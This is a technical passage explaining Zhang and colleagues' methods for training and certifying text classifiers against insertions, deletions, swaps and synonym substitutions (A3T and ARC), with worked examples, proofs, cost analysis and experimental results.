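Insertions fit the same pattern because a rule can replace a symbol with itself plus something else. The table's symbols are words in the first three rows and characters in the last two.

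| Edit | Matched piece | Replacement | Length before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | nice | enjoyable, pleasant | 1 → 1 |
| Deletion of a stop word | the | (nothing) | 1 → 0 |
| Duplication | pretty | pretty pretty | 1 → 2 |
| Swap of neighbours | ou | uo | 2 → 2 |
| Slip onto the next key | a | as | 1 → 2 |

### What a specification means

Write the input as x = x₁…x_m. A string z belongs to S(x) if someone can pick pieces of x, the i-th running from position l_i to position r_i, and assign a transformation to each, so that

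1. every piece satisfies the match function of its transformation;
2. no two pieces overlap;
3. no transformation T_j has more than δ_j pieces;
4. z is x with every chosen piece replaced by a string s_i from the corresponding replacement set:

$$z = x_1 \dots x_{l_1-1}\; s_1\; x_{r_1+1} \dots x_{l_k-1}\; s_k\; x_{r_k+1} \dots x_m.$$

Choosing no pieces leaves x unchanged. All the pieces come from the original string, so the replacements happen in parallel and no rule applies to the output of another.

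Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with "This house is nice". One rule replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", another swaps two adjacent vowels, and each has a budget of one. The only adjacent vowels are the "ou" in "house", so there are two choices for that word, three for "nice", and six strings in all:

| "house" | "nice" kept | "enjoyable" | "pleasant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | This house is nice | This house is enjoyable | This house is pleasant |
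| Swapped | This huose is nice | This huose is enjoyable | This huose is pleasant |

The word "pleasant" also has adjacent vowels, but the swap rule cannot apply to them because they are not in the original sentence. For the same reason, raising the synonym budget to two has no effect here, since only one part of the original sentence matches the synonym rule.

The ban on overlaps matters even with a single rule. With vowel swaps, "beau" yields only "beau", "baeu" and "beua", however large the budget. Two swaps in succession could also produce "baue", with the "e" moved two places, but the ban excludes this because "ea" and "au" share the letter "a". The ban also stops a word from drifting in meaning through repeated synonym substitutions, a defect that Jia and colleagues had found in an earlier attack.

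### How arbitrary is "arbitrary"?

In a table comparing methods, Zhang and colleagues later described the transformations that this language covers as "arbitrary". The term is fair in that the user may choose any test on a piece of text and any finite list of replacements for it. However, the language does not cover free paraphrase. A rule could match an entire sentence and return a list of paraphrases, but somebody would have to write the list, and a certificate would not cover any paraphrase missing from it. The language also does not cover edits to the results of other edits, unless the user works out the combined effect and writes it as a separate rule.

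A rule can take context into account only by including it in the piece it matches, because the match function depends only on that piece. For example, a rule that deletes "very" only after "not" must match "not very" and return "not". The word "not" then counts as part of the edit, so no other rule can replace it in the same string.

In the 2021 version, Zhang and colleagues narrowed the language slightly by giving each transformation two fixed lengths, s and t. A transformation replaces pieces of exactly s symbols with strings of exactly t symbols, as in the last column of the first table. The number of times each transformation has been applied then determines how far the rest of the string has shifted, which helps a verifier that splits a specification into cases with exact numbers of edits.

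A rule whose replacements differ in length must be split into several rules, and giving each the original budget can allow too many replacements. Suppose a rule may replace "film" with "movie" or "motion picture", once in total. Two rules with a budget of one each would allow both replacements in a text that contains "film" twice. To keep the original limit, one could separately check two specifications, each with only one of the rules.

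### The size of the spaces

A specification of two or three lines can describe a very large set of strings, especially when the symbols are characters, because a text has more characters than words and nearly all of them can change.

In a text of 100 characters, for example, there are 4,753 ways to choose two non-overlapping pairs of adjacent characters to swap. There are then 114,000 ways to replace two of the remaining 96 characters, each with one of five characters on neighbouring keys. Together, these give about 540 million combinations, and the total grows roughly with the fourth power of the text's length.

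### Searching with HotFlip

Robust training needs an estimate of the worst loss in this set. One way to get it is to search for a bad string, and HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2018, does so without running the network on every candidate. It runs the network once forwards and once backwards on the current string, which gives the gradient g_i of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position i. Replacing symbol a at that position with b then changes the loss by approximately

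$$g_i \cdot \big(e(b) - e(a)\big),$$

where e(a) is the embedding of a. If the gradient is (2, −1), a replacement that moves the embedding by (0.1, 0.3) lowers the loss by about 0.1, while one that moves it by (0.2, −0.1) raises it by about 0.5. HotFlip prefers the latter. A deletion or insertion shifts every later symbol, so its estimate needs a term for each of those positions as well.

HotFlip combines edits with a beam search, which keeps the k most promising strings, tries one more edit on each, and again keeps the best k. The search can fail because its linear estimate may be poor for a replacement that is far away in the embedding space. It can also fail when two edits do harm only in combination, because the string with just the first edit may drop out of the beam.

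HotFlip can also be used in training, where it searches for harmful versions of each example for the network to learn from. Zhang and colleagues observed that search can apply any kind of edit but may miss the worst string, while interval bounds cover every string but can greatly overestimate the range of possible outputs. Huang and colleagues had made interval bounds work well for substitutions.

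### A3T: search some edits, bound the rest

A3T therefore divides the specification into two parts, S_aug for search and S_abs for bounds. For a training example (x, y), it does the following:

1. It searches S_aug(x) and keeps the k most harmful strings that it finds.
2. Around each of these strings z, it encloses the set S_abs(z) in a region and propagates the region through the network, which gives an upper bound on the loss over S_abs(z).
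3. It returns the largest of these bounds as the worst-case loss to train on.

The result can be below or above the true maximum. Suppose S_aug(x) contains three strings, whose true worst-case losses under the remaining edits are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with upper bounds of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3. If the search returns only the first two, A3T trains on 0.8, which is below the true maximum of 0.9. If it also returns the third, A3T trains on 1.3, which is above it.

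As written in Zhang's thesis, the algorithm applies the bounded edits to the string that the search has already edited. After a duplication produces "nice nice", a synonym rule can therefore change one of the copies, although the semantics of the language forbid it. This does little harm in training because it only adds a few strings to the set.

Zhang and colleagues chose by hand which transformations to bound and which to search, and treated this choice as a hyperparameter. They bounded substitutions, which replace a word with a synonym or a character with one from a neighbouring key, and used search for deletions, insertions, duplications and swaps.

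### The hull of the bounded edits

For the bounding step, Zhang and colleagues generalised the simplex that Huang and colleagues had used for substitutions. Suppose a string has two symbols with one-dimensional embeddings, both equal to 0, so that x = (0, 0). One permitted edit changes the first value to 1 and another changes the second to 1, so a single edit gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). With a budget of two edits, the construction doubles the distance of each of these points from x, which gives (2, 0) and (0, 2). The convex hull of x and these two new points is a triangle. The string with both edits, (1, 1), is the midpoint of the triangle's longest side, so the hull covers it without anyone having to generate it. The hull also contains points that correspond to no string, such as (2, 0), and these points make the bound looser.

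The construction works because the effects of separate edits add up, which they do because edits cannot overlap. For four symbols with values (0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9), swapping the first two changes the string by (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), and swapping the last two changes it by (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5). The sum of these changes is the effect of both swaps. If the middle pair could be swapped together with the first pair, adding the changes would give (0.7, −0.1, 0.7, 0.9), which is not a rearrangement of the original symbols.

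The bounding construction fails when an edit changes the string's length, because the edited and original strings are then vectors of different sizes. A3T therefore has to handle deletions, insertions and duplications by search. Swaps preserve length, so A3T can either search over them or bound them.

### Experiments on news and film reviews

Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on SST2 and on AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into four topics. They built nine specifications from seven transformations. For the character-level networks on AG News, the specifications allowed up to two substitutions by neighbouring keys, combined with up to two swaps, deletions or insertions. For a word-level network on SST2, they allowed up to two synonym substitutions, combined with up to two stop-word deletions, up to two duplications, or both. For a character-level network on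 SST2, they allowed the same kinds of typing errors as on AG News, but at most one of each.

Measuring exhaustive accuracy for every network required testing every string in each space, so the character-level spaces were kept small. On AG News, swaps could change only the first 35 characters of a text, and deletions and insertions only the first 30.

The experiments tested two versions of A3T, one that used HotFlip for the search and one that searched the space explicitly. They compared both with ordinary training, training on randomly edited examples and training on HotFlip's examples. For three of the nine specifications, the table gives percentages for accuracy on unedited text, accuracy under the HotFlip attack and exhaustive accuracy.

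| Training | AG News characters: swaps, substitutions | SST2 words: deletions, duplications, synonyms | SST2 characters: insertion, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 / 71.5 / 60.1 | 82.4 / 54.8 / 42.4 | 77.0 / 51.0 / 24.4 |
| Random edits | 87.5 / 75.7 / 68.2 | 81.0 / 56.1 / 46.2 | 74.5 / 57.0 / 33.8 |
| HotFlip | 86.6 / 85.7 / 84.9 | 81.2 / 69.0 / 51.0 | 76.1 / 70.4 / 33.4 |
| A3T, HotFlip | 86.4 / 86.4 / 86.4 | 78.8 / 68.1 / 55.1 | 72.4 / 66.3 / 44.7 |
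| A3T, explicit search | 86.9 / 86.8 / 86.8 | 77.7 / 69.8 / 59.8 | 71.6 / 65.0 / 55.2 |

On AG News, A3T with explicit search raised exhaustive accuracy from 60.1% to 86.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unedited text. HotFlip training alone reached 84.9%, so most of the gain did not require bounds. The task may have been easier because only a short prefix of each article could be edited.

SST2 was harder. With all three word-level transformations, exhaustive accuracy rose from 42.4% to 59.8%, while accuracy on unedited sentences fell from 82.4% to 77.7%. Testing only with the HotFlip attack would have hidden most of A3T's advantage, because HotFlip training scored 69.0% under attack and A3T 69.8%, although their exhaustive accuracies differ by almost nine points. The attack was even more misleading with character insertions, where the HotFlip-trained network scored 70.4% under attack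 but 33.4% exhaustively, slightly less than the network trained on random edits. It had apparently learned to resist little beyond the strings that HotFlip finds.

Averaged over the nine specifications, A3T with explicit search had an exhaustive accuracy 20.3 points above ordinary training and 6.7 above HotFlip training.

Zhang and colleagues also tried bounding every transformation in the specification. This is possible only for specifications made of swaps and substitutions, because both preserve length. On AG News it worked as well as A3T, with an exhaustive accuracy of 86.9%. On character-level SST2, the bounds were so loose that training against them reduced accuracy on unedited sentences to 58.8%, compared with 70.2% for A3T with explicit search and 77.0% for ordinary training.

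The effect of this on robustness is less clear because the published numbers conflict. According to the text, the resulting exhaustive accuracy of 47.0% is much lower than that of both A3T versions, but the results table gives 35.2% for A3T with HotFlip. For A3T with explicit search, the table gives 48.7%, but it also gives a gain of 15.7 points over ordinary training's 23.0%, which implies 38.7%. Only 38.7% is consistent with the reported averages. If 47.0% is correct, bounding everything gave the highest exhaustive accuracy of the methods tried on this specification. That would still be a poor result, because SST2 has about as many positive as negative sentences, and a program that always answered "positive" would score about 50% on both measures.

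### Limits of A3T

The bounds in A3T cover only the neighbourhoods of the strings that the search returned, so a low loss is no guarantee for the rest of S(x). If the search went through all of S_aug(x), the largest bound would be a sound upper bound for the whole space, because every string in S(x) results from some searched edits followed by some bounded ones. But that would take one interval propagation per string, or 4,853 for up to two swaps in a text of 100 characters, and every further searched transformation multiplies the number. Zhang accordingly says that A3T cannot certify the networks it trains.

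The bounds also do not cover insertions and deletions, the edits that most lacked certificates. When a specification contains only stop-word deletions and duplications, A3T has nothing to bound and reduces to HotFlip training.

Like Huang and colleagues' simplex, the hull requires the network's first layer to be affine (a weighted sum plus a constant). An LSTM has no such layer over the whole sentence, so A3T cannot be applied to recurrent networks.

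## 2021: Certifying an LSTM against insertions, deletions and substitutions together

A3T could not certify a network and did not work on LSTMs. Zhang and colleagues removed both limits with ARC, presented at EMNLP in November 2021. ARC takes an LSTM, a sentence x and a specification written in the 2020 language of match-and-replace rules. It computes one box containing every final state the LSTM can reach on any string in S(x), and certifies the sentence if every state in the box gives the correct label.

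Write LSTM(z, h) for the state that the network reaches if it starts in state h and reads the string z. As before, the state includes the memory cell. The network starts in h₀, a vector of zeros, so the set of final states is

$$F = \{\, \mathrm{LSTM}(z, h_0) \;:\; z \in S(x) \,\}.$$

ARC computes a box F̂ that contains F, without running the network on every string.

### Shared prefixes and merged states

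Zhang and colleagues explain the method with the phrase "to the movie". One rule deletes "to" or "the", and another replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies". Each rule has a budget of one, which gives nine strings:

| Deletion | "movie" kept | "film" | "movies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | to the movie | to the film | to the movies |
| "to" | the movie | the film | the movies |
| "the" | to movie | to film | to movies |

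An LSTM reads from left to right, so strings that start with the same words share the same states for those words. "To the movie" and "to the film" share the state after "to the", so a program can compute that state once and store it, a technique called memoisation. Processing the nine strings separately takes 21 evaluations of the LSTM cell, one per word. Sharing prefixes reduces this to 12, with one each for "to", "to the" and "the", and nine for the last words.

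Memoisation does not prevent the combinatorial explosion, though. If all the strings have the same length, each needs its own evaluation for at least its last word, because two strings that shared that evaluation would be identical. The twenty-word sentence from the first section, with three synonyms per word and a budget of three, has 32,551 variants, so the network has to compute 32,551 final states even if every shared prefix is stored.

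A box can represent many states at once, but the verifier must determine which states it may merge. After one word of an edited "to the movie", the network has read either "to" or "the". If the verifier merged these two states and kept no other information, it would have to allow every possible next word after both. It would then include "the the film", which no permitted edit produces. It would also lose count of the deletions, because "to" can come first either when nothing has changed yet and the next word can still be deleted, or when "the" has already been deleted.

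One workaround is to run a separate interval propagation for every choice of words to delete, since each choice fixes which words can appear at each position. But a sentence with eight stop words, of which up to two may be deleted, needs 37 propagations, and allowing duplications would multiply that number.

ARC merges two states only if the same continuations are possible from both. In the specification language, those continuations depend only on how much of the original sentence has already been processed and how many uses of each rule remain. This is because the match functions apply only to non-overlapping pieces of the original sentence. ARC can therefore put states that agree on both quantities in the same box and continue from it as if it were a single state.

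### Counting edits exactly

To keep track of the remaining budget, Zhang and colleagues define a tight perturbation space, S₌. It has the same rules as S, but each rule T_k must apply exactly δ_k times instead of at most δ_k times. With exactly one deletion, "to the" can become "to" or "the", but cannot stay unchanged.

A specification with budgets δ₁, …, δ_n splits into

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} (\delta_k + 1)$$

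exact ones, because each rule can apply 0, 1, … or δ_k times. The running example splits into four: no edit, one deletion, one substitution, and one of each. Together, their tight spaces make up S(x).

Let x₁:ⱼ be the first j words of the input. The central definition in ARC is the state set

$$H(S, i, j) = \{\, \mathrm{LSTM}(z, h_0) \;:\; z \in S_{=}(x_{1:j}),\; |z| = i \,\}.$$

H(S, i, j) contains the states that the network can be in after reading the i output words produced by applying exactly the edits in S to the first j input words. D means exactly one deletion and ∅ means no edits. For "to the movie", H(D, 1, 2) contains the state after "the" and the state after "to", since deleting either word of "to the" leaves the other. H(∅, 2, 2) contains only the state after "to the". H(D, 2, 2) is empty because a deletion always shortens the text.

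If the whole input has m words, the set of final states is

$$F = \bigcup_{S'} \bigcup_{i \ge 0} H(S', i, m),$$

where S′ runs over all the exact specifications.

### The recurrence

The definition still refers to every edited string, so it is impractical to compute directly. A formula comes from considering x_j, the last word of the prefix. The edited pieces cannot overlap, so either no edit touches x_j or x_j is the last word of exactly one piece.

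If no edit touches x_j, the edited text ends with x_j. The i − 1 words before it come from applying the same edits to the first j − 1 words. The network is therefore in some state in H(S, i − 1, j − 1) when it reads x_j.

If a rule T_k produced the end of the text, it matched the last s_k words of the prefix and replaced them with t_k words. The text before the replacement is an edited version of the first j − s_k words, with length i − t_k and one fewer use of T_k. The network therefore starts from a state in H(S_k↓, i − t_k, j − s_k), where S_k↓ is S with δ_k reduced by one, and reads one of the permitted replacements.

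Together, the two cases give

$$\begin{aligned}
H(S,i,j) = \;& \{\, \mathrm{LSTM}(x_j, h) : h \in H(S, i-1, j-1) \,\} \\
& \cup \bigcup_{k} \{\, \mathrm{LSTM}(z, h) : z \in f_k(x_{a:j}),\; h \in H(S_{k\downarrow},\, i-t_k,\, j-s_k) \,\},
\end{aligned}$$

where a = j − s_k + 1, f_k is the replacement function of T_k, and k runs over the rules that have at least one use left in S and match the piece from a to j. The calculation starts from H(∅, 0, 0) = {h₀}, and sets with a negative index are empty. A program fills in the sets from short prefixes to long ones.

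The lengths s_k and t_k are all that distinguishes one kind of edit from another here:

| Edit of the last piece | s → t | Set from which the network arrives | Words it then reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1 → 0 | H(S_k↓, i, j − 1) | none |
| Substitution | 1 → 1 | H(S_k↓, i − 1, j − 1) | a synonym |
| Duplication | 1 → 2 | H(S_k↓, i − 2, j − 1) | the word twice |
| Swap of neighbours | 2 → 2 | H(S_k↓, i − 2, j − 2) | both words in reverse order |

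Handling a deletion requires no cell evaluation, only copying states from one set to another. Each copy has one fewer deletion available and accounts for one more input word.

Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that the recurrence produces exactly the sets in the definition. For the empty prefix without edits, both give the single state h₀. Now suppose the recurrence is right for all shorter prefixes, and take any string of length i in S₌(x₁:ⱼ). One of the two cases applies to its ending. Removing that ending leaves a string whose state is, by assumption, in one of the earlier sets, so the recurrence produces the state of the full string.

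The recurrence also adds only strings that belong in the set. Appending x_j or a permitted replacement to a string from an earlier set gives a string with the right length and number of edits, and no pieces overlap. As long as every rule matches at least one word, each step refers only to shorter prefixes, so the argument is not circular.

The proof depends on the language's restrictions. If a rule could apply to another rule's output, the last few words might result from several successive edits, and the two cases would no longer cover every possibility. For specifications that contain only substitutions, the bookkeeping is the same as in the dynamic program by Xu and colleagues, except that their table holds partial sums of a linear bound instead of hidden states.

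Up to this point there is no approximation. The sets contain individual states, and they grow as fast as the number of strings.

### Replacing the sets with boxes

In the interval version, a single box Ĥ(S, i, j) takes the place of each set and joins take the place of unions. The cell becomes the interval LSTM cell of Jia and colleagues, written here with a hat:

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat H(S,i,j) = \;& \widehat{\mathrm{LSTM}}\big(\alpha(\{x_j\}),\; \hat H(S,i-1,j-1)\big) \\
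& \sqcup \bigsqcup_{k} \widehat{\mathrm{LSTM}}\big(\alpha(f_k(x_{a:j})),\; \hat H(S_{k\downarrow},\, i-t_k,\, j-s_k)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The final box F̂ is the join of all the boxes Ĥ(S′, i, m). Empty boxes add nothing to a join.

The term α(f_k(…)) is the smallest box around the embeddings of the permitted replacements. If a replacement has several words, each position gets its own box, so the boxes also cover mixtures of the replacements. For example, if a rule may replace "not bad" with "quite good" or "rather nice", the boxes also cover "quite nice" and "rather good". The certificate remains valid, but it has to hold for more strings than the user asked about.

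Soundness follows from the same induction. The box for the empty prefix contains h₀. Suppose the boxes for all shorter prefixes contain every true state. The box α contains the embedding of every permitted word, the interval cell's output box contains the result for every pair of word and state in its inputs, and a join contains both of its input boxes. The new box therefore contains all of H(S, i, j), and by induction F ⊆ F̂.

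Zhang reports that the first implementation of duplication included some strings with three duplications when the budget was two. Its certificates were still valid, since a network that is right on a set of strings is right on every subset, but the bounds were looser than necessary until a later version fixed the error. If the code had instead left out a permitted string, it could have issued false certificates, and nothing in the output would have revealed the mistake.

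### "To the movie" in boxes

A made-up cell with a single number as its state makes it possible to follow the whole calculation by hand. Let

$$h' = 0.5\,h + e,$$

starting from h = 0, where e is 0.1 for "to", 0.2 for "the", 0.5 for "movie", 0.6 for "film" and 0.4 for "movies". The box for the two substitutes is [0.4, 0.6]. Write R for exactly one substitution and DR for one deletion and one substitution.

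| Box | Calculation | Result | Cell evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ĥ(∅, 0, 0) | start | 0 | 0 |
| Ĥ(∅, 1, 1) | 0.5 · 0 + 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ĥ(∅, 2, 2) | 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ĥ(∅, 3, 3) | 0.5 · 0.25 + 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Ĥ(D, 0, 1) | copy of Ĥ(∅, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ĥ(D, 1, 2) | 0.5 · 0 + 0.2, joined with Ĥ(∅, 1, 1) | [0.1, 0.2] | 1 |
| Ĥ(D, 2, 3) | 0.5 · [0.1, 0.2] + 0.5 | [0.55, 0.6] | 1 |
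| Ĥ(R, 3, 3) | 0.5 · 0.25 + [0.4, 0.6] | [0.525, 0.725] | 1 |
| Ĥ(DR, 2, 3) | 0.5 · [0.1, 0.2] + [0.4, 0.6] | [0.45, 0.7] | 1 |

Both cases of the recurrence contribute to Ĥ(D, 1, 2). If the deleted word is "to", the network has read nothing so far and now reads "the", which gives 0.2. If the deleted word is "the", the network keeps the state it had after "to", which is 0.1. The join of the two is [0.1, 0.2]. The verifier no longer distinguishes the two deletions, so one evaluation with "movie" covers both "the movie" and "to movie".

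Four boxes belong to the full input: 0.625, [0.55, 0.6], [0.525, 0.725] and [0.45, 0.7]. Their join is F̂ = [0.45, 0.725]. The calculation took 7 interval-cell evaluations, compared with 21 ordinary evaluations for the nine strings run separately. (With so short a phrase, three separate interval propagations, one for each choice of deletion, would also take seven. ARC pulls ahead as the number of such choices grows.)

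Insertions are handled the same way, except that i exceeds j. Suppose a further rule may duplicate one word, and write P for exactly one duplication. Then H(P, 3, 2) contains the states after "to to the" and "to the the". In the first string, "the" is untouched, so the network reads it once from 0.15, the state after "to to", and reaches 0.275. In the second, the network reads "the" twice from 0.1, the state after "to", and reaches 0.25 and then 0.325. The box is therefore [0.275, 0.325].

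### Where a real LSTM loses precision

The bound in the example is exact, because the ends of F̂ are the lowest and highest of the nine true final states: 0.45, for "to movies", and 0.725, for "to the film".

This happens because the state is a single number and the cell's output increases with both the previous state and the word value, so the lowest output comes from the lowest of each. That pair belongs to a real string, because any state in the earlier set may precede any of the permitted words. We can therefore trace each end of a box back, word by word, to a single string that attains it.

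In a real LSTM, the state has many coordinates, and the box's bounds in different coordinates come from different strings. Suppose that deleting "to" leaves the state (0.1, 0.9) and deleting "the" leaves (0.9, 0.1). The join contains every point with both coordinates between 0.1 and 0.9. If the next update adds the coordinates, the true result is 1 for both strings, but the computed interval is [0.2, 1.8]. The products in the gates loosen the bounds further, as they do for substitutions.

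ARC merges states in this way after every word, which Jia and colleagues did not need to do for substitutions, but it can enforce a budget on the number of changes, which their boxes cannot. Suppose the same made-up cell reads three words with the value 0, each of which may change to a word with the value 1. If all three may change at once, the final state can be as high as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and a box at every position gives the interval [0, 1.75]. With a budget of one change, the final state can be at most 1, when the last word changes, and ARC finds the interval [0, 1].

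Zhang and colleagues point out that the recurrence would also work with descriptions of sets other than boxes, such as zonotopes, which can have slanted sides and so record some of the dependence between coordinates. It needs only a sound version of the cell and a sound join.

### The cost of a certificate

For a given exact specification, the position in the input fixes the length of the output:

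$$i = j + \sum_{k} (t_k - s_k)\,\delta_k.$$

For example, after exactly one deletion and two duplications, the first ten input words have become eleven. All other sets with the same S and j are empty. A sentence of m words has about m² possible pairs of i and j, but only about m of them matter for each budget combination, so the work grows linearly with sentence length.

In the example with three synonyms per word and a budget of three, there are four budget combinations, one for each number of substitutions from zero to three. Each input word needs at most seven evaluations, four if it stays the same and three if it changes. Twenty words therefore need at most 140 interval-cell evaluations, instead of 32,551 separate runs of the network. For forty words, the number of strings rises to 273,901, but ARC needs at most 280 evaluations.

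Zhang and colleagues state the cost in general as

$$O\Big( m \cdot n \cdot \prod_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k \Big)$$

cell evaluations for n rules. An interval evaluation has to track a lower and an upper bound, which adds only a constant factor. They treat the lengths of the replacements as constants too, although a replacement of t words takes t evaluations.

This formula can understate the computation when there are many rules, because it multiplies the budgets δ_k, while the number of budget combinations is the product of the δ_k + 1. For ten rules with a budget of one each, the product of the budgets is 1, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. For a fixed number n of rules with positive budgets, the two products differ by a factor of at most 2ⁿ, so the theorem holds if n counts as a constant, but each additional rule with a budget of one doubles the computation.

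One of the specifications that Zhang and colleagues tested shows the difference. It was written for film reviews and has four rules for stock phrases and punctuation, each with a budget of one, plus up to two synonym substitutions. The product of the budgets is 2, while the number of combinations is 48. That is still manageable, and they are right that these factors are small for the specifications they had in mind. The number of combinations would become unmanageable for a user who wanted to cover dozens of separate kinds of edit, especially because a rule whose replacements differ in length has to be split into several rules.

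ARC is fast for specifications with two rules. Zhang and colleagues raised the budgets for duplications and synonym substitutions together from one to five. Certifying the whole SST2 test set took 3.6 minutes on average on a single graphics processor, although the largest perturbation space at the highest budget contained about 10¹⁰ strings. They used code written for these particular edits, which makes better use of the processor's parallelism. Their general implementation, which accepts any user-defined rules on strings, is slower, and in their experiments they used it only for the film-review specification.

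### From the final box to a bound on the loss

The verifier passes F̂ through the network's final layer and compares the label scores as before. In the example, suppose the right label's score is 3h and the wrong label's is h + 0.5. With h in [0.45, 0.725], the right score lies in [1.35, 2.175] and the wrong one in [0.95, 1.225]. The loss is then at most 1.225 − 1.35 = −0.125, which certifies all nine strings.

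The bound is looser than it could be because it combines the highest wrong score, which occurs at h = 0.725, with the lowest right score, which occurs at h = 0.45. Subtracting the right score's formula from the wrong score's before bounding gives 0.5 − 2h, which is at most −0.4.

For training, the same ranges also give a bound on cross-entropy. Jia and colleagues use the fact that a common loss such as this is built from functions whose extreme values occur at the ends of the intervals. Cross-entropy falls as the right score rises and grows as any wrong score rises. If l_y is the lower end for the right label y, and u_c the upper end for a wrong label c, the loss on every string in S(x) is at most

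$$\hat L = -\log \frac{e^{\,l_y}}{e^{\,l_y} + \sum_{c \ne y} e^{\,u_c}}.$$

In the example, L̂ is about 0.63, while the loss on the unedited "to the movie" is about 0.39.

### Training on the bound

Zhang and colleagues train on the same weighted mixture of ordinary loss and upper bound as Jia and colleagues, but call the weight λ instead of κ. With λ = 0.8, the example contributes about 0.58.

At a join, the gradient passes only to the box that supplied the relevant end. In the example, the lower end of F̂ comes from "to movies" and the upper end from "to the film", so a training step uses these two strings, as well as the original sentence through the ordinary loss. In a real LSTM, the ends may not correspond to any string, and training then also works to shrink the part of the box that the approximation added. The main difference from A3T is that training does not have to search for harmful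 strings, as A3T did for deletions and duplications.

As in the earlier work on substitutions, λ and the factor ε that scales the synonym boxes start at zero. For LSTMs on SST2, they grow over 16 epochs and then stay at their maximum for 8 more. For bidirectional LSTMs on the longer IMDB reviews, and for Tree-LSTMs, the two phases last 20 and 10 epochs. The networks' hidden state and memory cell each have 100 dimensions.

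They fixed the maximum λ at 0.8 in the substitution-only experiments, following Jia and colleagues. For mixed specifications they tuned it, trying values from 0.5 to 1.0 for LSTMs and from 0.05 to 0.10 for Tree-LSTMs, so the bound had far less influence on training the Tree-LSTMs.

A synonym box can grow gradually from a point to its full size, but a deletion or duplication can't be partly applied. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the maximum of ε to 0 for specifications with only deletions and duplications. The full budget of edits applies from the start, and only the rising λ makes the transition gradual.

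For a specification with up to two synonym substitutions, the ARC paper gives the maximum of ε as 2 and describes ε only as controlling the radius of the synonym sets. In the formula that Jia and colleagues use, ε = 1 already gives the full box, and ε = 2 would stretch it to twice its extent around the original word. If ARC's training code uses ε in the same way, it trains the network against a larger region than the certificate requires. This could reduce accuracy somewhat, but it cannot make a certificate invalid, because ARC computes certificates on the finished network for the perturbation space the user specified.

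## 2021–2024: Bidirectional networks, trees and attention

ARC's recurrence fits a network that reads a sentence once from left to right and passes only its last state to the classifier. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues also adapted it to bidirectional LSTMs, to LSTMs whose classifier uses the states from every step, and to Tree-LSTMs. In 2024, they adapted it to a small transformer. Each adaptation changes what counts as a partial sentence, and therefore which states the verifier may put in the same box.

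### Reading in both directions

A bidirectional LSTM consists of two LSTMs, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and the classifier uses the output of both. The forward half needs nothing new. For the backward half, the verifier reverses the input and every rule with it. Write x^R for the string x in reverse order. A rule with match function φ and replacement function f becomes

$$\varphi^R(x) = \varphi(x^R), \qquad f^R(x) = \{\, z^R : z \in f(x^R) \,\}.$$

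For example, one of the rules that Zhang and colleagues wrote for film reviews shortens "one of the most" to "the most". The backward LSTM receives this phrase as "most the of one". The reversed match function restores the original word order and matches the phrase, and the reversed replacement function returns "most the". If the verifier reversed only the text, the rule would not match, so the verifier would leave out strings that the user had allowed and could issue false certificates. Reversing the rule makes no difference for single-word synonyms.

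Budgets and the ban on overlaps do not depend on the reading direction, so the reversed rules produce exactly the strings of S(x) in reverse. Both final boxes are therefore sound, and computing both takes roughly twice as much work as computing one.

The verifier loses some precision when the classifier combines the two boxes, because the boxes don't record which forward state belongs with which backward state. For example, suppose the made-up cell from before, h′ = 0.5h + e, reads two words with the value 0, one of which may change to a word with the value 1. If the first word changes, the forward LSTM ends at 0.5 and the backward one at 1. If the second changes, these values are swapped. The sum of the two states is never more than 1.5, but each box is [0, 1], so the verifier's upper bound on the sum is 2.

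### Half-finished edits

Some classifiers average the hidden states from all steps, as the network of Jia and colleagues did, or use attention to give each state its own weight. The verifier then needs a box for every step i containing every state the network can reach after reading i words of an edited string.

The sets H(S, i, j) that ARC already computes do not include all of these states, because they contain only states in which every edit is finished. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rule that swaps two neighbouring words, applied to "to the". After one word, the network has read "to" if the words are unchanged and "the" if they are swapped. The state after "the" is in none of the sets, because the swap is only half done at that point. With the earlier values of 0.1 for "to" and 0.2 for "the", the box for the first step should be [0.1, 0.2], but the finished-edit sets give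 only 0.1. After the second word, the swap is complete and no state is missing from the sets.

This problem doesn't affect a classifier that uses only the last state, because every edit is finished by the end of the sentence. It doesn't arise with duplications either, because the state halfway through "to to" is the same as the state after an ordinary "to". The problem matters for swaps and for replacements of whole phrases.

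The remedy is a larger set, G(S, i, j), which also contains the states in the middle of the last edit. Let f_{k,l} return only the first l words of each replacement that rule T_k allows. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
G(S,i,j) = \;& H(S,i,j) \\
& \cup \bigcup_k \bigcup_{l=1}^{t_k - 1} \{\, \mathrm{LSTM}(c, h) : c \in f_{k,l}(x_{a:j}),\; h \in H(S_{k\downarrow},\, i-l,\, j-s_k) \,\},
\end{aligned}$$

where a = j − s_k + 1 and k runs over the rules that match, as before. The states possible at step i are the union of G(S′, i, j) over all exact specifications S′ and all j. For "to the", the new part supplies the missing state with l = 1: the network starts from h₀ and reads the first word of "the to".

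Zhang and colleagues print a slightly different recurrence, which causes two errors if implemented literally. First, it lets an edit or an untouched word follow a state from G, which may itself be in the middle of an edit. For "to the movie", this would add the string "the movie" by stopping a swap after its first word. The extra string only loosens the bounds. The second error is more serious because it omits strings with deletions. The printed formula counts the words of a replacement from one, so it skips deletions, which have no replacement words. Starting every edit from the finished-edit sets H, as in the formula above, avoids both errors.

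Zhang and colleagues put the cost at

$$O\Big( m \cdot \max_k t_k \cdot n \cdot \prod_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k \Big)$$

cell evaluations, which is the earlier formula multiplied by the length of the longest replacement. Little of this is extra work in practice. The network passes through the half-finished states on its way to the finished ones, so the verifier only has to keep them.

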